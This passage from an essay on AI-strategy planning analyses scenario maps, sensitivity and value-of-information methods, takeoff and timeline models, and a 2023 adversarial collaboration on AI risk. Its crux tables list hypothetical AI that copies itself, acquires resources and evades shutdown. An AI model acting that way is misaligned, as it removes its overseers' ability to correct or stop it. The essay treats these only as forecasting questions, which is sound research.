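The Centre's limit of ten is high for the field. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who recommends two to four scenarios because decision-makers can't relate to more in a systematic way. Seeve's *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (2018) gives three to six as an example of a small set. Most planners also use few variables. Roth et al. (2024) report that planners occasionally build scenarios from three factors and more rarely from more than three, and that critics call the tool reductionist by design.

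These numbers come from practitioners' experience, and there seems to be no experiment comparing how well people decide with four scenarios, ten or a hundred. Even the evidence that scenarios help at all is weak. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls empirical evidence of their effect on executives' judgment almost nonexistent, though it describes how one of four scenarios led the delivery company UPS to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* warns that much of the evidence may be unreliable because it consists of practitioners' accounts of their own projects. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of how well scenarios have worked in policymaking, also concludes that researchers still need to build up the evidence.

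A limit of four would not settle how many cells a strategy map can have. People comparing scenarios have to keep all of them in mind, but someone looking up advice on a map needs only one cell. With seven yes/no variables, that person answers seven questions to find the right cell out of 128. The limit matters more for a funder, who has to compare many cells to decide where to spend money.

### When a large space is still usable

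A large map is unusable if people have to read or write it cell by cell. A minister who spent three minutes on each cell would need more than six hours to read 128 cells and about 109 hours to read 2,187. Its writers would need far longer, because they have to justify the advice in every cell.

The charge is weaker against a short rule. A rule that mentions only some of the variables covers every combination of the others. If it specifies two of seven yes/no variables, it covers 32 cells, and if it specifies three, it covers 16. For example, the arguments so far suggest a crude rule for all 128 cells:

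1. Attempt a decisive act only if the lead is large, takeoff is fast, offense has the advantage, the leader's AI is trustworthy, rivals are few and secrets hold.
2. Otherwise, if the parties can detect cheating, negotiate binding limits.
3. Otherwise, work on inspection methods and agree on limits that are already easy to check.

The first line covers 2 cells, because verification can take either value, and each of the other lines covers 63. The rule is too simple in places. For example, ordinary regulation may be enough where the lead is small, takeoff is slow and defense has the advantage, so the rule should have a line for that case. After five or six such corrections, it would still fit on one page.

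A short rule exists only if neighboring cells usually have the same best strategy. If every change in every variable changed the best strategy, the rule would need a line for each cell and would save no work. This is unlikely in AI strategy, since the map includes only a handful of strategies and many variables matter only in a few cells. But counting cells can't show how much a reader loses by following a crude rule, because that depends on how much worse the rule's strategy is than the best one in the cells it gets wrong.

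The space also shrinks over time, because each yes/no variable that becomes known halves the number of cells left. One of the Centre's original 25 parameters was the result of the US presidential election of November 2024, which was settled while the staff were still working. A government that learns three of seven yes/no variables before it has to choose needs advice for 16 cells, but people who have to prepare earlier can't benefit from this.

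### What grouping can hide

Any short version of a large map groups many cells together and offers the same advice for all of them. Grouping does no harm if the cells share a best strategy. Johansen's example from Norwegian defense planning comes close to meeting this condition. He describes possible threats by actor, goal, method and means, and sorts them into six classes, such as strategic attack, coercive diplomacy and terrorist attack. Every threat belongs to exactly one class, and the classes help planners define the tasks the armed forces must be able to carry out.

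The Centre grouped its combinations by storyline, but it also merged a variation into another scenario when it judged that changing a parameter, such as scalable alignment in an arms race, would make no real difference to decisions. It acknowledges that this lost some nuances, and the experts who reviewed the drafts found one of these. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. After the feedback, they added an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without open war, which a government would prepare for very differently.

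A group can also contain cells that need opposite strategies. Suppose a group has 20 equally likely cells, and the leader's AI is trustworthy in 12 of them. With the payoffs used earlier, a decisive act is worth 60 units in those 12 cells and −100 in the other 8, so its average is −4. Negotiating is worth 10 in every cell. The best single strategy for the group is therefore to negotiate, which is wrong in the 12 cells where the AI is trustworthy.

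Grouping combinations into scenarios also hides how many combinations each scenario covers. A reader who sees five scenarios may assume they are about equally likely, even if one covers 80 combinations and another covers 5. The number of combinations isn't a good guide to likelihood either, since one combination may be more likely than 50 others together. The Centre chose not to estimate how likely its scenarios were, because it wanted readers to take each one seriously.

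Seeve's method avoids some arbitrary choices. It scores every combination by how well its pairs of values fit together, keeps the most consistent ones, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000, and places them on a two-dimensional chart so that planners can pick a few that differ clearly. Seeve used it with Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. But two combinations that look very different can require the same strategy, while two that differ only in whether the leader can trust its AI may require opposite ones. Scenario discovery avoids this problem by sorting cases according to whether a plan fails in them, but it only works if there is a specific plan to test.

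## Which variables change the decision

Scenario discovery requires a specific plan to test, but a mapmaker often has to choose variables before anyone has written one. One alternative is to rank the variables by importance and drop the lowest-ranked ones. But "importance" can mean how much a variable changes the outcome or whether it changes which option is best, and a variable can change the outcome a great deal without changing the best option. Several models of AI progress come with a ranking of their inputs, but most of these rankings measure how much each input changes a forecast, so a mapmaker can't simply copy them.

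### Two options and four variables

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two meanings can diverge. Take the cell with a large lead, a fast takeoff and an advantage for offense, and measure the lead before any theft or copying. Score each strategy by its chance of avoiding catastrophe:

- A decisive act scores 0.8 if alignment is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. Fast diffusion lowers either score by 0.2.
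- A cooperative process scores 0.7 if verification works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A large number of actors lowers either score by 0.1.

The four variables are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value.

If all four variables take their favorable values, the act scores 0.8 and the process 0.7. A small map might contain these values as unstated assumptions. But averaged over all 16 combinations, the act scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 and the process scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. A leader who trusts the favorable defaults chooses the act and gives up, on average, five percentage points of safety.

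### Changing one variable at a time

The simplest way to rank variables is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. An analyst picks a baseline value for every input, then moves one input from its low value to its high value while holding the others at baseline, and records how much the result changes. After repeating this for each input, the analyst charts the changes as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Analysts call this chart a tornado diagram because of its funnel shape.

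Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis in the 1960s, used this kind of test as a first step. In his procedure, analysts build a model without probabilities and vary its inputs one at a time to see which deserve more attention. They then assign probabilities to those inputs and work out the value of learning more about them. Analysts who stop after the first step know which inputs affect the result, but not yet which ones affect the decision.

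In the example, with the favorable values as the baseline, alignment difficulty has the longest bar because it moves the act's score by 0.6. Verification moves the process's score by 0.4, diffusion moves the act's by 0.2, and actor count moves the process's by 0.1. At this baseline, diffusion changes the decision and verification doesn't, even though verification's bar is twice as long. If diffusion is fast, the act's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the process, at 0.7, becomes the better choice. If verification fails, the process's score falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the leader still chooses the act.

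Which variables change the decision also depends on the baseline. If alignment is hard at the start, the process wins 0.7 to 0.2, and changing any one of the other three variables doesn't reverse that. An analyst who changed one variable at a time from there would conclude that only alignment difficulty matters. The directors in Phillips's example did better because they made several assumptions worse at once.

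### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based measures let all the inputs vary together, so they don't need a baseline. The analyst gives each input a range of values with probabilities, runs the model many times and measures the variance of the results, or how widely they spread. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol worked out how to divide this variance into shares due to single inputs and shares due to interactions between them.

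If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order Sobol index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains by itself, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other variables, and repeats this for each of Xᵢ's other values. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance.

The total index also includes every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part:

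Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input except Xᵢ. If an input's effects simply add to those of the others, its first-order and total indices are equal. If its total index is much larger, its effect depends on other inputs. The measure of complexity that Puy and colleagues used builds on these indices.

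In the example, alignment difficulty moves the act's score 0.3 above or below its average, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. Diffusion moves it 0.1 either way, which adds 0.01. Alignment difficulty therefore explains 90% of the variance in the act's score, and diffusion 10%. Verification explains 94% of the variance in the process's score, and actor count 6%.

These indices measure effects on the outcome more carefully than a tornado diagram does, but a variable can affect the outcome without changing the choice. Suppose a fifth variable, a nuclear war unrelated to AI, has a 50% chance of happening and would halve both scores. It would account for about a third of the variance in the process's score, so it would look like one of the most important things to know. Yet it could never change the choice, because the option that was ahead would stay ahead. Diffusion explains none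 of the variance in the process's score, but it can change the choice because it affects the alternative.

An analyst can get closer to the decision by studying the difference between the two scores. Without the war, alignment difficulty explains 63% of the variance in that difference, verification 28%, diffusion 7% and actor count 2%. Actor count still has a share, although it never makes a different option strictly better in any of the 16 combinations.

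### What it is worth to learn a variable

Howard's last step measures the decision directly. The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if a decision-maker learns a variable before choosing. For a variable X with possible values x, it is

V(X) = E over x of [max over options of E(score | x)] − max over options of E(score)

The first part is the score the decision-maker gets by learning x and then picking the best option, averaged over all the values x might take. The second part is the score of the best option for someone who learns nothing, which is 0.45 in the example. If the same option is best for every value of x, the two parts are equal and the variable is worth nothing, however much it changes the scores.

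For alignment difficulty, the calculation has three steps:

1. If alignment is easy, the act scores 0.7 on average (0.8 less the average loss of 0.1 from diffusion). The process scores 0.45, so the leader chooses the act.
2. If alignment is hard, the act scores 0.1 and the leader chooses the process, which scores 0.45.
3. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is (0.7 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575. Learning alignment difficulty is worth 0.575 − 0.45 = 0.125.

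The table repeats this for the other variables. Its last column instead shows how much the best expected score would rise if somebody could make the favorable value certain.

| Variable | Best option if favorable | Best option if unfavorable | Value of learning it | Value of making it favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Act, 0.70 | Process, 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Verification | Process, 0.65 | Act, 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
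| Diffusion | Act, 0.50 | Process, 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Actor count | Process, 0.50 | Tie, 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |

Learning all four variables is worth 0.131, less than the 0.225 total of their separate values, because learning different variables can prevent the same mistake. Learning whether verification works adds nothing once the leader knows how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the act scores 0.7, more than the process does even when verification works (0.65). If alignment is hard, the act scores 0.1, less than the process does even when verification fails (0.25). In 15 of the 16 combinations, a leader who knows only the difficulty of alignment chooses as well as one who knows all four variables. In the remaining combination, alignment is easy, diffusion is fast, verification works and there are few actors, and the process scores 0.7 while the act scores 0.6.

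In this cell, adding one variable to the map would therefore provide about 95% of the benefit of adding all four. This supports using a small map, but the usual three-variable map leaves that variable out.

Learning the number of actors is worth zero, but this result is fragile because the process and the act tie at 0.40 when there are many actors. If many actors lowered the process's score by 0.15 instead of 0.1, learning their number would be worth 0.025. Before dropping a variable because its value is zero, a mapmaker should check whether a small change in the scores would make it useful.

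A variable may also be worth working on even if learning it is worth zero. Learning the number of actors is worth nothing, but reducing it would raise the expected score by 0.05, because having fewer actors improves an option that the leader would choose anyway. For a government that can promote mergers or license developers, the last column of the table may matter more than the column before it. A funder might use both columns, paying for forecasts where learning a variable is valuable and for practical work where changing it is. In this example, making verification work is worth 0.20, more than learning all four variables.

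### When the information is unreliable

These calculations assume that the leader learns the truth, but tests of alignment can be wrong. Suppose a test's result is "easy" or "hard" and is right with probability q in either case. If the leader takes the act after an "easy" result, the act's expected score is 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.6q. This exceeds the process's 0.45 only if q is above 58.3%. A less accurate test is worth nothing, because a sensible leader would choose the process whatever the result.

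If the test is 75% accurate, the act scores 0.55 after an "easy" result. That result comes up half the time, so the average score is (0.55 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.50. The test is therefore worth 0.05, less than half the value of a perfect test.

A weak test can also do harm. If the test is right 55% of the time and the leader trusts it completely, the act scores 0.43 after an "easy" result, and the average falls to 0.44, below the 0.45 the leader would get with no test. A map with alignment difficulty as an axis makes this mistake easy to make, because it shows what to do if alignment is easy but not how sure of that the reader has to be.

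Reliability can also change the order of the variables. A test of alignment has to be right more than 83% of the time to be worth as much as a perfect answer about verification, 0.075. A study of inspection methods that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.055, slightly more than a test of alignment that is right 75% of the time. So a mapmaker might reasonably prefer to add verification if governments can test inspections in advance and nobody can yet test alignment well.

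Even a perfect result is worth less if it comes late or the laboratory ignores it. If waiting for the result lowers the act's score by 0.1, learning the difficulty of alignment is worth 0.075 instead of 0.125. If there is no delay but only a 40% chance that the laboratory will follow the result, it is worth 0.05.

### When the leader already has an opinion

Information is worth most to someone who is close to changing their mind. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, learning which it is is worth 0.125. If the leader is already 90% confident that it is easy, they prefer the act, which scores 0.64 on average. Learning the truth then helps only in the 10% of cases where alignment is hard, when the leader switches to the process and scores 0.45 instead of 0.1. The information is then worth 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035.

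The value of checking peaks at about 0.146, where the leader puts the chance of easy alignment at 58.3% and the two options are tied. Two people who agree on every score in the example can therefore disagree about which variables belong on the map if they start from different probabilities. A laboratory that is nearly certain its system is safe will see little reason to add an axis for alignment difficulty, while a government that is unsure will think it the most useful axis. If the laboratory is overconfident, it will underestimate the value of checking, so the people who most need the information may be the least willing to seek it.

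### Variables that matter only together

The most serious problem with ranking variables one by one is that they can interact. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the act always scores 0.65, while the process scores 0.9 if verification works and there are few actors, and 0.3 otherwise. The process averages 0.45, so a leader who knows neither variable chooses the act.

If the leader learns only that verification works, the process's expected score rises only to 0.6, because there may still be too many actors, and the act is still better. The score also rises to 0.6 if the leader learns only that there are few actors, so learning either variable alone is worth 0. If the leader learns both, there is a one-in-four chance that both are favorable, and the process then beats the act by 0.25. Learning both is therefore worth 0.0625.

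If two variables change the decision only in combination, a mapmaker who values each variable separately and drops those worth nothing would drop both. The two parameters about warnings can be missed for the same reason, because they matter only if a visible failure occurs and governments respond to it.

Whether a tornado diagram shows this interaction depends on the baseline. If both variables are favorable at the baseline, changing either one reverses the choice, so the analyst keeps both. If both are unfavorable, changing either one alone leaves the choice the same.

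The total Sobol index is safer here. For the process's score, each variable has a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds, because the remaining third of the variance comes entirely from the interaction. Given that gap, an analyst should keep the two variables together until someone has tested them as a pair. The analyst also has to apply the index to the right score. The leader initially prefers the act, whose score never varies, so an analysis of that option alone would find nothing.

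A mapmaker can also calculate the value of learning several variables together. There are only 127 ways to choose one or more of seven variables, so a computer could check them all in an instant. Scoring every option in all 128 cells is harder, and the result depends on those scores. But if one option wins by a wide margin in most cells, rough scores are enough there, and the mapmaker needs careful estimates only in the cells where two options are close.

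### What published models rank

Published models of AI progress are much more detailed than this example, but most predict when or how fast something will happen and include no options to choose between.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The model measures progress by the computing power used for the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson moved each input from a value that makes takeoff slower to one that makes it faster, while holding the others fixed, and ranked seven inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The computing power needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks had the largest effect, followed by the gap between that amount and the amount needed for an AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best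 guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, but anything from 10 to 100 million is considered plausible.

This ranking comes from changing one input to a forecast at a time. Epoch AI, which wrote the model's code, calls it a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The method is particularly weak here because the top two inputs constrain each other. If an AI that can do everything needs only 1,000 times more computing power than today's largest training run, the gap can't be 10,000. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations in which all the inputs varied together, and discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate much more work than it does. This reduced the typical gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. In a simulation with lower training requirements, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

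Whether that difference matters to a strategist depends on where the map's cutoff between fast and slow is. Lowering the training requirements moves the median case into a different cell if the cutoff is two years, but not if it is one year. Another input could lengthen takeoff from three years to ten without crossing either cutoff, yet it would look much more important if inputs were ranked by their effect on the forecast. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains why the speed should affect what people do. For example, a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warnings and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But the report describes this connection only in words and doesn't score any options.

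The ranking also depends on which outcome the analyst is forecasting. If the training requirements for full automation are held fixed, a narrow gap makes takeoff faster but delays its end, because AI systems become useful for research later and so do less to speed up their own development. A strategist who cares about how long the transition lasts would therefore draw different conclusions from one who cares about when it happens.

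AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more recent and more complicated example, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. Its website has main sliders for the five inputs that most affect both timelines and takeoff. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compares this 33-parameter model with its own 8-parameter model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One parameter in the larger model describes whether the length of tasks that AI systems can complete will grow faster than exponentially. According to METR, changing it could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

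On Convergence Analysis's two-axis table, changing that one parameter would move a reader in 2026 from the column for timelines under 5 years to the one for timelines over 20. If alignment is easy, the advice would then change from strategic advantage to cooperative development. The match is rough, because the table counts years until AI can replace a remote worker, which takes more than coding. The parameter matters for the forecast and probably for the choice of strategy, but METR's note argues that the measure of task length behind it is too poorly defined to give a reliable value.

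The smaller model leaves this parameter out. It assumes that at the start of 2026, AI companies' software is becoming five times more efficient each year, and it predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Its sensitivity analysis is closer to a first-order Sobol index than Davidson's, because it varies one input while drawing the others at random from their ranges. But it reports how far the median date moves instead of a share of the variance.

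The two inputs that delay that date most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to become to automate a given additional share of the work. The rest have modest effects. Many people might expect the importance of labor relative to computing power to matter, but it makes little difference because AI research gets rapidly growing amounts of both.

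If improvements become harder to find at a rate near the top of METR's range, the date moves only to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if AI has to become about 37 times more efficient to go from automating 50% of the work to 73%. The note concludes that dates after 2036 would need both inputs to be unfavorable. A tornado diagram would not show this, because each bar varies only one input.

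All of these dates are 5 to 20 years away, so they fall in the same column of Convergence Analysis's table. The two dominant inputs can therefore delay the forecast by years without changing the table's advice on easy or moderate alignment. For very hard alignment, though, the table's case for a moratorium is clearest when timelines are under 10 years. Inputs that could bring the forecast forward by two years matter more to the choice of strategy than inputs that could delay it by four, because 2032 is only about a year past the five-year line.

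METR's model also shows that making a model smaller can limit what it predicts. It treats judgment about which research to pursue as part of ordinary coding work, so it can predict when automation arrives but not how fast progress would be afterward. The AI Futures model can predict both. Readers of the eight-cell map need to know the speed of takeoff, so they need the larger model or another way to estimate it. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its parameter values educated guesses.

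*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the world economy, has an interactive page where users can change the inputs with sliders. The model covers investment, consumption, training runs and the share of work that AI does. Moving one slider at a time shows how each input affects the forecast. To find out which inputs matter for a decision, the user would have to add options, such as a tax on data centers or a limit on training runs, and see which inputs affect the choice between them.

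### A model that ranks by choice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people alive today would want someone to launch superintelligence, if it could kill everyone but could also cure diseases and aging. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400.

The simplest version has only two options, launching now or never launching. Launching now gives people a longer expected life if the risk of extinction is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth roughly the 40 years they would expect without launching. Raising the risk from 1% to 90% cuts expected life from 1,386 years to 140, but launching now is still the better option.

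The risk becomes important once there is an option to wait. Suppose the initial risk is p₀ and safety research reduces it by a fraction g each year. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g), the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With safety research that removes 10% of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 19%. Changes in the initial risk below that level still don't affect the choice. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. So whether a variable changes the decision depends on which options are available, and a mapmaker who adds a strategy may also have to add a variable.

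The rate of safety progress has a less obvious effect. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk removed by safety research each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress. If progress is very slow, people die of other causes while they wait and gain little safety. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. A tornado diagram using only the 1% and 90% rates would show a difference of less than two years and miss the middle of the range, which is the most important part.

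Other inputs matter less than one might expect. If life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, the best launch date moves earlier, but this effect soon levels off. Whether life would be somewhat better or 10,000 times better makes little difference to the date, although the second would make the expected outcome far more valuable. A preference for benefits that come sooner favors a later launch if life afterward would be no better than today, but an earlier one if it would be much better. An analyst who varied this preference at only one level of quality would miss one of these effects.

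Bostrom also treats safety tests as imperfect signals. In this version, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk and considers seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so one pass barely distinguishes them. But a system with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence against a risk that high.

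With tests, the best plan makes the launch date depend on their results, and Bostrom finds that it always does at least somewhat better than a plan made without tests. The gains are small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers will act on the results.

Competition can make much of this precision useless. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A leader four months ahead can't wait 1.7 years alone, let alone 9.4, so it would use its whole lead in either case. The rate of safety progress would change its decision only if progress were so slow that any waiting was pointless. But for two governments that could agree on a joint pause, the difference between two years and nine would matter a great deal.

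Bostrom's model depends on whose interests count, which nobody can learn by testing. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations for later work. If those count too, he notes, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. Someone who holds that view could accept all his estimates and still reject his launch dates. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and says a full answer would need other factors too.

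## Whether a few cruxes settle most strategic choices

In Bostrom's model, most of the inputs don't change what a leader who is only four months ahead should do. Other strategic choices may also depend on only a few questions. If so, people can settle those choices by finding and answering those questions, without agreeing on a whole map.

People who argue about AI risk call such a question a crux, but they use the word in two senses. A belief crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, and a decision crux is one whose answer would change which strategy is best. Whether powerful AI systems will tend to seek power is probably both. Whether inspectors could find a hidden data center is mainly a decision crux. The answer would do little to change an estimate of the risk, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty.

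### The case for a short list

In several of the analyses above, a few inputs matter much more than the rest. RAND's study of terrorism insurance started with 17 variables, and the answer depended mostly on two. METR's forecast of when AI will automate AI research depends mostly on two of its eight parameters. In the invented four-variable example, a leader who learned only how hard alignment is got about 95% of the benefit of learning all four.

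A short list would also help funders avoid wasting research money. Suppose there are 20 open questions about AI strategy, only three of which could change the best strategy, and a funder can pay for ten studies. Ten questions picked at random would probably include one or two of the important three, but a funder who knew which three mattered could study each of them three times.

It could also help people who disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

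### An experiment with two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration on AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023.

The 22 participants formed two camps of eleven. In an earlier tournament, the "skeptics" had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The "concerned" camp were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. The organizers found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then through a wider search.

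Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

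The median skeptic's estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned camp lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4, not to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since each camp could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well.

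Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side winning. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. The scholars had all finished their projects, so the figures leave out collaborations that broke down.

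### How much a question would change a belief

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate crux by its value of information, which here means how far a person expects their own estimate of the risk to move. In decision analysis, the same term means how much the information would improve the person's choice.

The study's worked figures match a standard formula. Let p be a person's estimate of the risk, and let H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with logarithms to base 10, measure how uncertain that estimate is. The value of a question C is

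V(C) = H(p) − [P(C) × H(p if C happens) + P(not C) × H(p if C doesn't happen)]

In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate would rise to 28% if AI can do this and fall to 15.7% if it can't. On the study's logarithmic measure of how informative a question is, this crux scores 0.0045. That is about 2% of the maximum, 0.217, which a question would score if its answer told her whether the catastrophe happens. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula still scores the second change higher, but it gives small changes near zero more weight than a measure based on squared differences would.

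Under this measure, a question is worth nothing to anyone who would give the same estimate after either answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data files, for example, Eve's estimate would stay at 3% whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people. A question about a frightening event is also worth little if the event seems very unlikely. If AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so the question scored low.

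The table gives the median share of the maximum value that five of the questions captured in each camp.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1.35% | 0.90% |
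| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

For both camps, the best question was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned camp's other top questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either camp, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are released.

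### How much a question would close the gap

The study's other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once a question has an answer. The question about METR scored best on this measure and was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

The study works through the pair with the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

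| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find these abilities, and Yael thinks it is 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into a 22% chance and conclude that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Averaging the two gaps in the table gives 21.7. The results probably differ because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert the percentage back into points. Either way, learning whether evaluators find these abilities should close only about one point of the gap.

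The gap shrinks only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so a dramatic demonstration, which some people hope will bring both sides together, would leave these two further apart. The median skeptic would move more, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave evaluators only a 1% chance of finding them.

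Answering some questions would widen the disagreement. Riley, in the concerned camp, puts the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, puts it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both expect the researchers not to change their minds, so the answer will probably leave Riley and Claire about 34 points apart, up from 30 now.

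Learning several answers would help more than learning one, but it is hard to know how much. After the METR question, the next six best questions each close between 1.4% and 2.8% of the gap for the median pair. If each of the seven closed its percentage of the remaining gap in turn, about 84% of the original gap would be left. This estimate is rough because the medians belong to different pairs and the questions may overlap or reinforce each other.

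The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would significantly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible but not logically necessary, and the study includes a counterexample. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think it is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether it will happen would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

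Much of the camps' dispute concerned what happens after 2030, so it was not of this kind. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned camp gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

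The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that chance alone would bring their current estimate above 0.1%.

### What has happened since 2023

Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a version of the study that appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. That version's subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration, while the original subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls."

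Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. A "yes" may also be hard to judge. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the self-replication criteria confusing and thought one was much harder to meet than the others, because an AI that needs specialized hardware would have to do the work of a team of engineers.

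The medians date from the spring of 2023, and the camps' members may have changed their views since. Some evidence suggests that the skeptics should have expected faster progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a weak secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then happened. But the faster progress may not have changed the skeptics' risk estimates much. In the 2023 study, learning that AI could solve novel mathematical problems would have moved the median skeptic only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

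### Getting better questions from experts

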